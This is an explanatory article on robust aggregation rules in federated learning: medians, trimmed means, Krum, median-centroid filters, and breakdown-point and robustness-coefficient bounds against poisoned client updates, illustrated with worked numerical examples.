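# Honest-majority assumptions in robust aggregation: how the share of honest clients limits median and centroid defences

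## Federated learning, poisoned updates and median-centroid aggregation

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate owners, such as phone users or hospitals. Each owner trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the resulting changes to a central server, which combines them into one new model. The combining step is vulnerable because the server cannot check the participants' work, and some participants may be faulty or hostile.

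Robust aggregation methods combine participants' updates in ways that limit the damage from poisoned ones. Many replace the plain average with some kind of middle value, on the reasoning that if most participants are honest (the honest-majority assumption), the middle of all the updates will lie near an honest one. How large the majority must be, and how much protection it gives, depends on the server's aggregation rule and on how much the honest participants differ.

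### One round of training

The model in federated learning is usually a neural network, which is essentially a long list of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts these parameters in small steps. Each step computes the gradient, a vector that gives, for each parameter, how fast the model's error would rise if that parameter increased, and then moves the parameters slightly in the opposite direction.

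*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google, 2016) sets out the procedure that most later work follows. In each round, the server sends the current model to a random fraction of the clients, which are devices or organisations that train on their own data. Each chosen client takes several gradient steps on its own examples and sends back the result. The server averages the results, weighting each by the number of examples the client holds, and the average becomes the model for the next round. In the simplest variant, each client computes one gradient and sends only that.

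Each client therefore sends the server an update, which is a vector of parameter changes or a gradient, with one entry for every parameter. Some versions send the changed parameters themselves, which is equivalent because the server can subtract the parameters it sent out. One of the image models in the Google experiments, tiny by current standards, had 1,663,370 parameters, so each client's update was a list of that many numbers.

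Clients send the server updates instead of data because data such as typed messages, photographs and medical records is private and often bulky. An update cannot hold more information about a client than the data behind it, and it usually holds much less. However, McMahan and colleagues noted that the gradient of one simple text model would reveal exactly which words a user had typed.

Under the same design, nobody but the client can check whether its update was computed correctly on real data, as Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) point out in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*. Some systems also hide the individual updates through secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that gives the server only the clients' average. Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, build an approximate median from a few such averages. Their method triples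 the communication and needs every client, including corrupted ones, to carry out the aggregation steps faithfully. Most median-based defences make the simpler assumption that the server can read each update separately.

### Poisoned data and poisoned updates

An attacker who controls some of the clients can tamper with their data or with the updates they send. Data poisoning changes the training examples but not the training procedure. In one form of label flipping, the attacker reverses the order of the labels, so that with ten classes numbered 0 to 9, a 3 is relabelled 6 and a 0 is relabelled 9. Update poisoning changes the vector that the client sends. A sign-flipping client multiplies its honest update by a negative number, which pushes the model towards higher error, while a cruder attacker sends random noise. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) call update poisoning "model poisoning"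 in *SoK*, a benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defences.

Update poisoning is more powerful than data poisoning, because an attacker who can send any vector can also send whatever training on doctored data would have produced. It also requires more access. According to Pillutla and colleagues, static data poisoning requires only the ability to overwrite a client's data set, whereas update poisoning requires control of the code that the client runs. The client's data may be clean during update poisoning. Chen, Su and Xu (2017), in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, assume that the attacked machines hold intact data and report false gradients. An aggregation rule treats both kinds of poisoning alike, because the server receives only a vector from each client.

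Attacks also differ in aim. An untargeted attack tries to lower the model's overall accuracy or stop training from converging. A backdoor attack is targeted, and plants a hidden behaviour that a trigger in the input sets off while ordinary accuracy stays normal. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that reads a stop sign as a speed limit when the sign carries a particular sticker. In their survey, most update-poisoning attacks are untargeted and most data-poisoning attacks are targeted. The model-replacement attack combines both methods to plant a backdoor. The attacker trains a backdoored model on doctored data, then multiplies the update by roughly the number of clients, n, to cancel the division by n when the server averages. The two aims need separate tests because a rule can preserve accuracy and still let a backdoor through. *LiBRA* (2026) reports that neither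 of two standard robust rules resisted a trigger of a few pixels in any configuration.

### Who counts as honest

In the theory, a malicious client is one that may send any update. Many papers call such a client Byzantine, a term Leslie Lamport and colleagues used in 1982 for components of a computer system that fail in arbitrary ways. An honest client follows the protocol by training the model it receives on its own data and reporting the true result. Here, n is the number of clients, f is the number of malicious ones and δ = f/n is the malicious fraction, so the honest fraction is 1 − δ. Notation varies between papers. In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) use m for the number of machines, α for the malicious fraction and n for the number of data points on each machine.

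Chen and colleagues deliberately assume a pessimistic model of the attacker. The malicious machines know all the data in the system, the server's program and the outcomes of the server's random choices. They may collude, and the attacker may take over a different set of machines in every round. Few real attackers could do all this, but a guarantee that holds against such an attacker does not depend on guessing what a real one will try.

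The definition does not depend on intent. A phone that returns garbage because of a failing memory chip counts towards f. A hospital that trains correctly is honest, even if its unusual patients make its update look odd. Early papers did not always apply this distinction strictly. Blanchard and colleagues list biases in how data are spread across machines among the possible causes of Byzantine failure, which would class some clients as Byzantine even though they follow the rules.

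An honest client can easily have atypical data. McMahan and colleagues treated this as a defining feature of federated learning: no single user's data represent the population. An aggregation rule receives only the updates, so it can identify unusual ones but cannot directly identify dishonest ones. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, measured the consequence on three medical data sets, each naturally split across four to six hospitals or regions. When every site had equal weight, the median-type rules gave the least influence to whichever honest site sent the most atypical updates. In the heart-disease data, this was the smallest site, a Swiss one with 6 percent of the training examples. In the breast-cancer and skin-lesion data, the larger sites lost influence, so small size alone cannot explain the effect.

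### Rules for combining updates

Call the clients' updates g₁, g₂, …, gₙ. The target is the honest centroid, meaning the average of the honest clients' updates, and the server cannot compute it directly because it does not know which clients are honest. An aggregation rule is a function that turns all n updates into one. The simplest is the mean:

mean = (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n

Many systems average client updates with weights that give clients with more examples more influence. With or without weights, a single malicious client can control the result, as Blanchard and colleagues prove. To make the unweighted mean of n updates equal a chosen vector U, the malicious client sends n·U minus the sum of the other clients' updates, which brings the total to n·U. The same method works for any fixed set of nonzero weights, so changing the weights doesn't prevent the attack unless the server already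 knows which clients to exclude.

The coordinate-wise median handles each parameter on its own. For the k-th entry of the result, the server lines up the n values that the clients sent for that entry, sorts them, and takes the middle one:

median[k] = the median of g₁[k], g₂[k], …, gₙ[k]

When n is even the usual convention is to average the two middle values. The trimmed mean also works entry by entry. The server picks a fraction β below one half, drops the βn smallest and the βn largest values, and averages what remains:

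trimmed mean[k] = (sum of the remaining values) / ((1 − 2β)n)

The trimmed mean is the ordinary mean when β, the fraction trimmed from each end, is 0, and it becomes the median as β approaches one half. In small groups, the trimmed mean and the median can coincide. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) uses four clients, so trimming one value from each end would leave two middle values, whose average is the median.

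Because the coordinate-wise median treats each parameter separately, it can discard every honest update. Suppose three honest clients send the updates (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Two of the three values for each parameter are zero, so the median is (0, 0, 0) and the model does not change, even with no attacker present. Attackers can also exploit this separate treatment. *SpectralKrum* (2025) notes that an attack vector can be small in every coordinate and still large in total length. For example, a shift of 0.01 in each of a million coordinates produces a vector of length 10.

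The geometric median treats each update as a single point in space. It is the point z with the smallest total distance to all the updates:

geometric median = the z that minimises ‖z − g₁‖ + ‖z − g₂‖ + … + ‖z − gₙ‖

Here ‖·‖ is ordinary straight-line distance. If the distances in this formula were squared, the minimiser would be the mean, as Chen and colleagues observe. The whole difference in robustness comes from that square. Squaring makes each update pull on the result in proportion to its distance, so an attacker gains by moving further out. That gain disappears with plain distances, because every update pulls with the same strength at any distance. For the three clients above, the geometric median is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), the same as the mean. In one dimension, it is the ordinary median.

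No formula gives the geometric median in general, so the server approximates it step by step with Weiszfeld's algorithm. The server starts from any reasonable guess z, such as the mean, and gives each client the weight 1/‖z − gᵢ‖, so that distant updates count for less. The weighted average of the updates becomes the new z, and the process repeats. Pillutla and colleagues replace any distance below a tiny constant with that constant, to avoid dividing by zero, and found that three to five repetitions gave a good answer. The geometric median is always some weighted average of the updates, but it can still be a poor direction for training. *SpectralKrum* warns that when clients' data differ enough for honest updates to form several clusters, the geometric median can fall between the clusters and match no client's own direction.

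Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, scores each update by the sum of its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours. The server uses only the update with the lowest score.

Multi-Krum averages several of the updates with the lowest Krum scores. Bulyan uses Krum to choose n − 2f candidates and then applies a trimmed mean to them. Centred clipping keeps every client but limits each update's deviation from a reference point, such as the previous round's aggregate, to a set radius τ. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) distinguishes coordinate-wise rules, which need malicious values to stand out in single dimensions, from distance-based rules, which need the honest updates to cluster. All of these rules need honest clients to outnumber malicious ones, and some need much more than a bare majority.

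### Median-centroid defences

A median is safe against extreme values but wasteful, because it makes little use of the values away from the middle. For normally distributed numbers, a textbook result puts the variance of the median at about 1.57 times that of the mean in large samples. A median-centroid defence tries to get the safety of the one and the precision of the other. It uses a median only to decide whom to trust, and then averages:

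1. Find a centre c, usually the coordinate-wise or geometric median of the updates.
2. Measure how far each client's update lies from c, by distance or by cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between the two vectors: 1 for the same direction, −1 for opposite directions).
3. Choose a cut-off.
4. Drop the updates beyond it, or give them less weight, and average the rest.

The measure chosen in step 2 affects which poisoned updates are caught. Cosine similarity ignores length, so an update that points in the right direction but is a thousand times too long gets a perfect score, though a distance test easily catches it. A short update that points in exactly the wrong direction may be close enough to the centre to pass a distance test, but cosine similarity detects it.

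Xu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Federated Learning Mitigates Client-side Training Data Distribution Inference Attacks*, published a rule of just this form, InferGuard. The centre c is the coordinate-wise median. The server keeps client i if

‖gᵢ − c‖ ≤ λ‖c‖

and averages the clients it has kept. If none passes, it uses the one update closest to c. The constant λ sets how strict the test is, and the authors chose it separately for each of five image data sets, from 1.2 to 3.0.

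InferGuard was designed to stop a malicious client from reconstructing other clients' private images, not to protect accuracy. The tests used ten clients, one of them malicious. On handwritten digits, the attack began in round 50, after which InferGuard never selected the malicious update, while Multi-Krum selected it in almost every round. Under InferGuard, the reconstructed images scored 0.22 for similarity to the real ones (1 means identical), compared with 0.40 or more under the ten methods it was compared against. When the attacker adapted by keeping its changes to the model small, the score rose to 0.48, close to the plain mean's 0.50, so InferGuard lost most of its advantage. The paper leaves a formal guarantee to future work.

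These settings may also not carry over to poisoning. The cut-off scales with the length of the median update, so an update of all zeros, at distance ‖c‖, passes whenever λ is at least 1. The exact reverse of the median update, at distance 2‖c‖, passes whenever λ is at least 2, as it was on three of the five data sets. A filter that accepts an update reversing the training step may be good enough against image reconstruction, but it looks far too loose against an attacker who wants to ruin the model.

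Adaptive federated averaging, from *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning through Adaptive Model Averaging* (Muñoz-González, Co and Lupu, 2019), uses the median of clients' similarity scores to filter their updates. The server first takes a weighted mean of all the clients' updates and computes each client's cosine similarity to that mean. It then computes the median and standard deviation σ of the n clients' scores, which takes much less computation than finding a median for every model parameter. If the average score is below the median, the server drops clients that score below the median minus ξσ, where ξ is an adjustable constant. Otherwise, it drops clients that score above the median plus ξσ.

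The server drops clients that are too similar to the mean because a client sending enormous values drags the mean towards itself and ends up as the best match to it. After each pass, the server recomputes the mean from the remaining clients, and it repeats this until it drops nobody, raising ξ each time to spare honest clients. It also records how often each client has passed and uses that record to set the client's weight in later rounds. The server permanently blocks a client once it calculates a 95 percent probability that the client's chance of sending a good update is 50 percent or less.

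If more than half the clients are honest, the median score always lies between scores that honest clients supplied, a property that Blanchard and colleagues state for single numbers. Muñoz-González and colleagues justify trusting the median with a slightly stronger claim, that it must be the score of an honest client, which is not always true. Suppose five honest clients score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9 and two malicious ones score 0.5 and 0.6. The median is 0.5, which belongs to a malicious client. For a filter, the weaker property is nearly as good, provided the honest scores are close together. If they are spread out, as in this example, malicious clients can shift the median a long way.

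*Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning* (2026) first discards client updates whose direction differs too much from that of an update the server computes on its own data, then takes the geometric median of the rest. It treats filtering alone as insufficient.

### Ten clients, two of them malicious

Suppose the model has a single parameter, so each update is one number. Eight honest clients send 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.2. Two malicious clients each send −9. Here n = 10, f = 2 and δ = 0.2, and the honest centroid is 1.0.

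The mean of all ten values is −1.0, an exact reversal of the honest step. The honest values add up to 8, so the two malicious clients must supply −18 between them to bring the total to −10. The median is 0.95, halfway between the fifth and sixth values in the sorted list: −9, −9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1, 1.2. If the attackers each sent −9 million instead, the mean would fall to about −1.8 million and the median would still be 0.95.

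A median-centroid defence with a cut-off of 0.5 keeps updates between 0.45 and 1.45. It therefore keeps the eight honest updates and discards the two at −9. The average of the remaining updates is 1.0, which equals the honest centroid.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean | −1.0 |
| Trimmed mean, one value off each end | −0.275 |
| Trimmed mean, two values off each end | 0.95 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.95 |
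| Geometric median | anywhere from 0.9 to 1.0 |
| Krum with f = 2 | 1.0 |
| Average of updates within 0.5 of the median | 1.0 |

The trimmed mean fails when it removes only one value from each end, because one of the two attackers' values remains. Its protection depends on the server guessing f correctly or too high. Krum's perfect score is partly luck, since it copies a single client's update and two clients' updates happen to equal the honest centroid.

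Weiszfeld's algorithm reduces the attackers' influence by weighting each value by the inverse of its distance from the current estimate. It starts from the mean, −1.0. Each malicious value is 8 away and gets a weight of 0.125, while an honest value of 1.0 is 2 away and gets 0.5. The first weighted average is 0.41, the second 0.83 and the third 0.87, approaching the interval from 0.9 to 1.0, where the total distance is smallest.

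Adaptive federated averaging reaches the right answer from the same bad start if all clients have equal weight. The cosine similarity between single numbers can only be 1 or −1. The first mean is −1.0, so the two malicious clients, which have the same sign, score 1 and the eight honest clients score −1. The median score is −1, the average is −0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.8. Since the average is above the median, the server drops clients scoring higher than −1 + 0.8ξ, which removes both malicious clients for any ξ below 2.5. The next mean is 1.0, all the remaining clients score 1, and the procedure stops.

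The example favours all these defences because the honest values are close together and the malicious ones are far away. If unusual data changed one honest client's update from 1.2 to 2.0, the honest centroid would rise to 1.1. The median would stay at 0.95, and the filter would drop that client along with the two attackers, giving 0.97. A cut-off of 1.1 would keep that client, but it would also admit a malicious update of −0.1.

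## What the breakdown point guarantees, and why it cannot exceed one half

Among the ten clients above, changing two attackers' values from −9 to −9 million moved the mean by almost two million but left the median at 0.95. The breakdown point measures this difference in robustness as the smallest fraction of the inputs that an attacker must replace to push a rule's output arbitrarily far.

### Two versions of the definition

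Let T be an aggregation rule and x = (x₁, …, xₙ) the updates that n clients would send if all were honest. An attacker picks k of the entries and replaces them with anything at all, which gives a new list y. The finite-sample breakdown point of T at x is

(1/n) × the smallest k for which the distance ‖T(y) − T(x)‖ has no upper limit.

*Breakdown and groups* (Davies and Gather, 2005) takes this version of the breakdown point from 1983 work by David Donoho and Peter Huber. Frank Hampel had introduced the idea in a 1968 thesis, in an asymptotic form that replaces the list of n values with a probability distribution. In that form, the breakdown point is how far the distribution must move, on a scale from 0 to 1, before the output can grow without limit. Replacing a share ε of the population moves the distribution by at most ε. For the mean and the median, the two versions agree once n is large.

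Hampel (2005), in *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, recalls intending the breakdown point as a companion to a finer tool, a linear approximation of how an estimate responds to a little contamination. The breakdown point marked the amount of contamination at which that approximation must have become useless. As a rule of thumb, Hampel found the approximation very accurate up to a quarter of the breakdown point and still usable somewhat beyond half of it.

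Some authors define the breakdown point by adding bad values to a good sample instead of replacing good ones. Under that convention the mean of N values breaks down at 1/(N + 1), the figure in *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017). In federated learning, an attacker replaces values by taking over existing clients and adds values by signing up new ones. Either way the median fails when half of the final group is malicious, so to break the median of eight honest clients, an attacker must take over four of them or add eight malicious ones. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) find the same factor of about two in *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* and explain that one replacement is a deletion plus an insertion.

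### The mean breaks at once, the medians at one half

Since a single malicious client can set the mean to any vector, its breakdown point is 1/n, which tends to zero as n grows.

For the median of single numbers, suppose f < n/2 and all the honest values lie between a and b. The median can exceed b only if at least half of the n values do, and only the f malicious values can exceed b. The same reasoning applies below a, so the median stays between a and b whatever the attackers send. Once f reaches n/2, the attackers can all send the same huge value M. At least one of the middle values is then M, and the median grows without limit as M does.

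Davies and Gather (2007), in *The Breakdown Point*, write the result as ⌊(n + 1)/2⌋/n, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With 11 clients this gives 6/11, slightly more than one half, because the definition uses the smallest number of attackers that can break the rule. The rule survives one attacker fewer, here 5 of 11, and that share is always less than half.

This proof applies to the coordinate-wise median one parameter at a time, so the guarantee depends on the share of honest values for each parameter. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD*, point out that the bad values need not come from the same clients for every parameter. With five clients and eight parameters, two bad values per parameter could corrupt every client's update, and each median would still lie within the range of that parameter's honest values. Krum returns one client's whole update, so in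 this case it would return a corrupted one.

The geometric median needs a different argument. Suppose every honest update lies within distance r of some point c, and let z be a point at distance D from c. Moving from c to z adds at least D − 2r to the distance from each honest update and saves at most D on each malicious one. The total distance therefore changes by at least (n − f)(D − 2r) − fD. If z is the geometric median, its total cannot be larger than the total at c, so this quantity is at most zero, and

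D ≤ 2(n − f)r / (n − 2f).

The bound is finite only when f < n/2. Chen and colleagues use a lemma with the same constant.

Both proofs rely on a cap on how hard one distant update can pull the estimate. Huber (1984), in *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators*, proved that any estimate that minimises a sum of symmetric penalties has a breakdown point of one half if the pull is capped and never weakens with distance. A pull that fades to nothing generally does worse, according to *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (2025). If distant updates are penalised no more than moderately distant ones, the estimate can settle on a small, very tight cluster of attackers instead of a larger, looser honest one.

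### Four attackers, then five

Suppose the attacker takes over more of the ten clients, starting with those that send the highest values. When four compromised clients send −9, the six honest clients send 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1. The fifth and sixth values in the sorted list are 0.8 and 0.9, so the median is 0.85, which is inside the honest range. A filter that keeps values within 0.5 of the median keeps only the six honest clients, and their average is the honest centroid, 0.95.

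A fifth attacker takes over the client whose value was 1.1. The two middle values are now −9 and 0.8, so the median is −4.1. The filter accepts values from −4.6 to −3.6, but no client has sent a value in that range. InferGuard falls back on the update nearest to the median, but here −9 and 0.8 are equally near. If the five attackers had sent −9 million instead, the median would be about −4.5 million.

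With a sixth attacker, the median is −9. The filter works smoothly again, but the server keeps all six attackers and discards the four honest clients.

The median would fail at five even without the convention of averaging the two middle values. A server that always took the higher one would get 0.8 here, but the attackers could then send +9 instead.

### Why no other rule does better

A cleverer rule might be expected to survive a fifth attacker. It cannot, if four things are true:

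1. The server has nothing to go on except the updates.
2. No client is known in advance to be honest, so the guarantee must hold whichever clients are malicious.
3. The attackers can form a cluster as tight as the honest one, somewhere else.
4. The honest centroid could be anywhere.

Suppose five clients send 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, and the other five send the same values minus 10. The two groups have centres at 0.92 and −9.08. Either group could be honest, with the other made up of attackers who copied its values and shifted them by 10. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so it must give the same answer, and any single answer is at least 5 away from one of the two centres. If the attackers shift their copy by L instead of 10, the error is at least L/2 in one of the two cases, and L has no limit. More computing power or a better outlier detector does not help, because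 the input does not show which group is honest. Choosing a group at random does not give a guarantee either, since it would be right only half the time.

Statisticians usually prove the bound from a property called translation equivariance: if every update shifts by c, the output shifts by c. The mean, both medians, the trimmed mean and Krum all have it. Oja (2005), in *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, gives a one-line version for an even number of clients, n = 2k:

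T(x₁ + c, …, x_k + c, x_{k+1}, …, xₙ) − T(x₁, …, x_k, x_{k+1} − c, …, xₙ − c) = c

The first list is the second shifted by c, so the outputs differ by exactly c. Each list differs from the original in only k entries. At least one output must therefore lie c/2 or more from T(x), and the attacker can make c arbitrarily large. Davies and Gather extend the bound to odd n, where it is again ⌊(n + 1)/2⌋/n. No translation-equivariant rule has a higher breakdown point than this, and the median reaches it.

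The number of parameters lowers the bound only if the rule has to meet a stricter symmetry, in which its output must also follow any stretching of the axes. Davies and Gather take three points at the corners of an equilateral triangle, where symmetry forces such a rule to return their mean. If one client moves its corner straight outwards, the new triangle is a stretched copy of the old one, so the output is still the mean of the corners, and one client in three controls it. In p dimensions the same construction gives a bound of 1/(p + 1), which is close to zero for a neural network. The geometric median does not follow stretches and the coordinate-wise median does not follow rotations, so this lower limit does not apply to them and both keep a breakdown point of one half.

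### What each escape gives up

Every method that exceeds the one-half limit drops one of the argument's assumptions. The server may have trusted data of its own, so that it no longer depends on the updates alone. It may know that a particular hospital is honest, so that it can trust that client's update. It could also keep a separate model for each group of clients instead of producing a single answer.

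Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, note that a rule without memory is permutation invariant, meaning that shuffling the updates among the clients leaves the output unchanged. Tracking clients over time removes that limitation by letting the rule distinguish clients by their past updates. It does not by itself defeat an attacker who controls half of them, because the malicious clients can behave from the first round as if their false centre were the true one, and the whole record is then consistent with either half being honest. Memory helps against attackers whose behaviour over time differs from any that honest clients would show.

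Other attempts to avoid the one-half limit assume that attackers cannot imitate honest clients well enough. Davies and Gather compare the camp 1.5, 1.8, 1.3 with a distant camp at 1.51 + λ, 1.8 + λ, 1.3 + λ. The median still fails as λ grows, but some other translation-equivariant rule could use the difference of 0.01 to recognise the original camp. They take this as a sign that the link between equivariance and breakdown is fragile. Rousseeuw (2005), in *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, was less convinced, because breakdown concerns the worst case, which includes an exact shifted copy. Rousseeuw's argument looks stronger for federated learning. An attacker who can read the honest updates can copy them exactly, and one who cannot may still get close enough, because the server does not know the exact shape of the honest camp either.

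The one-half limit assumes that the centroid could be anywhere. If the server knows the range of honest updates, that assumption fails and a breakdown point of 1 is easy to achieve. For example, if the server shortens every update to length τ or less before averaging, the result is never longer than τ, even when every client is malicious. A rule that always returns zero never breaks down either. Similarly, one step of centred clipping moves the output by at most τ from the reference point, whatever the clients send, but Karimireddy and colleagues proved an accuracy guarantee for it only up to 10 percent malicious clients.

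### Thresholds of the basic rules

| Rule | Condition on f | Most attackers tolerated, n = 10 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | f = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coordinate-wise median | f < n/2 | 4 | 49 |
| Geometric median | f < n/2 | 4 | 49 |
| Trimmed mean, fraction β off each end | f ≤ βn, with β < 1/2 | 2 if β = 0.2 | 20 if β = 0.2 |
| Geometric median of k batch means | 2(1 + ε)f ≤ k ≤ n, for a fixed ε > 0 | 2 if k = 5 | 24 if k = 50 |
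| Krum | 2f + 2 < n | 3 | 48 |

Papers write the condition f < n/2 in several ways. Xie and colleagues use f ≤ ⌈n/2⌉ − 1, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up, which is equivalent for whole numbers. The medians can be computed without knowing f. Krum and the trimmed mean require f, or an estimate of it, as a setting, and their guarantees hold only if the true number does not exceed that setting.

The trimmed mean's condition follows from counting. If f clients are malicious, any malicious value above every honest one is among the f largest, so the server removes it by trimming at least f values from that end. If the server trims fewer than f, such a value can remain in the average.

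Chen and colleagues proposed the batch-means rule, in which the server divides the clients into k equal batches, averages the updates in each batch and takes the geometric median of the averages. Averaging first reduces the noise in honest updates, but one malicious client spoils its whole batch. If ten clients form five pairs, three attackers in different pairs spoil three of the five averages. An entirely honest batch can also give a poor average by chance. The slack ε leaves room for such batches, because the spoiled and unlucky batches together must stay below half. The rule reduces to the ordinary geometric median when k = n and to the mean when k = 1.

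The extra 2 in Krum's condition, n > 2f + 2, comes from how it scores vectors. Each vector's score is the sum of squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours. If f attackers all send the same distant vector, each has f − 1 neighbours at distance zero, so its score includes a distant honest vector only if n ≥ 2f + 2. The theorem by Blanchard and colleagues requires the strict inequality because n − 2f − 2 appears in the denominator of its error bound. With ten clients and four attackers, the attackers still cannot push Krum's output arbitrarily far, but the theorem's error bound no longer applies.

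### A median-centroid defence is as strong as its weakest step

A median-centroid defence computes a centre, applies a cut-off and averages the updates that pass. Attackers need to defeat only one of these steps, so the defence tolerates only as many attackers as its least robust step does.

Attackers cannot move a fixed cut-off, such as the radius of 0.5 above, but the server has to choose it without knowing how spread out the honest updates are. Many filters therefore compute the cut-off from the updates. One common choice is a multiple of the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median of the clients' distances from the centre. Because the MAD is a median, it stays bounded while f < n/2, so a minority of attackers cannot break the defence by inflating the cut-off.

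Attackers can also shrink the MAD to zero, which Davies and Gather count as breakdown. This requires changing ⌊n/2⌋ of the n inputs when no values repeat, but can require changing only one when some do. In their example of eleven numbers, five equal 1.3 and one is 1.0. Changing the 1.0 to 1.3 makes six of the eleven equal, and the MAD drops to zero. A filter based on it would then keep only the clients at exactly 1.3 and discard five honest ones. The output stays bounded but loses the precision that averaging was meant to add. Repeated values are common when clients round their updates to a few bits or when most entries are zero.

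The standard deviation is a much worse choice for setting the cut-off. Suppose two of the original ten clients are attackers who send −9, and the defence keeps every value within three standard deviations of the median. The standard deviation is 4.0, so the cut-off is 12.0. The attackers are only 9.95 from the median, so both pass and the output is the plain mean, −1.0. They would also pass if they sent −9 million, because the standard deviation would grow with the size of the attack. This defence therefore fails with two attackers, whereas the median alone would withstand four.

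Adding clients does not fix this. With 100 clients, one attacker can send a very large value M. The filter drops M, but M alone raises the standard deviation to about 0.1M, so a second attacker's value of 0.29M gets through. Hampel recalls that the breakdown point explained why various outlier-rejection rules performed surprisingly badly in practice.

A defence that keeps a set number of updates is also limited by that number. Mean-around-median, proposed by Xie and colleagues, averages the n − q values nearest to the median for each parameter, where q is the number of attackers the server expects. It tolerates at most q attackers, however robust the median is. With ten clients and q = 2, it keeps eight values. If the client at 1.2 also turns malicious and sends −9, only seven honest values remain, so the eighth must come from an attacker. The result is −0.275, or about −1.1 million if the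 attackers send −9 million.

A step outside the statistics may limit how many malicious participants a system can tolerate. *GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater et al., 2026) computes an approximate coordinate-wise median without a central server, using cryptography to hide each participant's values. The median alone would tolerate almost n/2 malicious participants, but the system requires f < n/4 because its multiplication protocol and the random committees that run it need a larger honest share.

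### A bounded error can still be large

The definition distinguishes only between finite and infinite error. Ke and Avella Medina (2026), in *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, instead measure the fraction of inputs an attacker must change to move an estimate by a chosen amount η, and recover the classical figure by letting η go to infinity. In the running example, the eight honest values have a median of 1.0. An attacker can shift it by 0.1 by changing two values and by 0.15 by changing three, but needs to change four for any larger shift. Here the classical figure is a fair summary, because the honest values are close together. If they ran from −5 to 5, a median anywhere in that range, including one with the wrong sign, would satisfy the guarantee.

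A robust rule's output can be poor even with no attackers. Karimireddy and colleagues describe an odd number of honest clients that each send +1 or −1 with equal probability. With many clients, the average is close to 0, but the median is always +1 or −1. They observe that researchers in classical robust statistics looked for rules whose output stays finite under heavy contamination, without much concern for the quality of that output.

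Theorems about training therefore add conditions beyond the number of attackers. For the coordinate-wise median, Xie and colleagues also require the true gradient to be longer than √(n − f) times the typical deviation of an honest update, or about 2.4 times for n = 10 clients and f = 4 attackers. This condition may hold early in training. Near a minimum, the gradient shrinks towards zero but the noise from sampling the data usually does not, so the condition eventually fails even if the clients and the number of attackers stay the same.

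The breakdown point also describes only a single round, but training repeats the aggregation hundreds or thousands of times, and small errors in a consistent direction add up. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that, with enough clients, an error proportional to δ can remain under any rule without memory, however long training runs, even on problems with a single, well-defined minimum.

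## How the error grows before breakdown

*Quadratically Regularized Medians in Metric and Wasserstein Spaces* (2026) notes that a large minority of attackers can still shift the geometric median significantly. The size of the shift depends mainly on the number of attackers and on how much the honest updates differ from one another.

### The robustness coefficient

Attackers can hide within the spread of the honest updates, so it makes sense to measure a rule's error relative to that spread. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, call an aggregation rule F (f, κ)-robust if, for any n updates and any group S of n − f of them,

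‖F(g₁, …, gₙ) − ḡ‖² ≤ κ × (the average of ‖gᵢ − ḡ‖² over the group S)

where ḡ is the average of the updates in S. When S is the honest group, ḡ is the honest centroid, the left side is the squared error, and the right side is κ times the variance of the honest updates. The inequality has to hold for every group of that size because the server does not know which one is honest. A smaller κ is better, and κ = 4 allows an error of two honest standard deviations.

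In the example with ten clients, the eight honest values had a variance of 0.015. Two attackers moved the median to 0.95, which is 0.05 from the honest centroid, so the squared error was 0.17 times the variance. With four attackers, the median was 0.85 and the centroid of the six remaining honest clients was 0.95, so the squared error was 1.09 times the variance of those six values. Both ratios are for particular inputs, but κ has to cover the worst possible inputs.

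### A lower bound for every rule

If all honest updates are identical, their variance is zero, and a rule with any finite κ must return exactly that common update. Allouah and colleagues turn this into a limit on every rule. Suppose n − f clients send 0 and f clients send 1. The clients that sent 0 could be the whole honest group, so the rule must return 0. But f of those clients could instead be the malicious ones. The honest group would then consist of n − 2f zeros and f ones, with

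mean = f/(n − f)  and  variance = f(n − 2f)/(n − f)².

The output 0 misses this mean by f/(n − f). Dividing the squared error by the variance gives

κ ≥ f/(n − 2f), or equivalently κ ≥ δ/(1 − 2δ).

Of ten clients with f = 4, six send 0 and four send 1. The rule must return 0 even though the honest group may be two zeros and four ones, with a mean of 0.67. As f approaches n/2, nearly all clients in this honest group send 1, the group's variance shrinks towards zero, and the bound goes to infinity.

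### An upper bound for the medians

The distance argument that showed why the geometric median survives any minority also limits κ. Take the honest centroid as the reference point, and use each honest update's own distance from it instead of one radius for all. If D is the distance from the geometric median to the honest centroid, then

D ≤ 2(n − f)/(n − 2f) × (the average distance of the honest updates from their centroid).

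The square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares. Squaring both sides therefore shows that the geometric median is (f, κ)-robust with

κ = 4(1 + f/(n − 2f))².

For single numbers, the median and the geometric median are the same, so the bound applies to the coordinate-wise median in each parameter. Squared errors and variances both add up across parameters, so the same κ holds for the whole vector.

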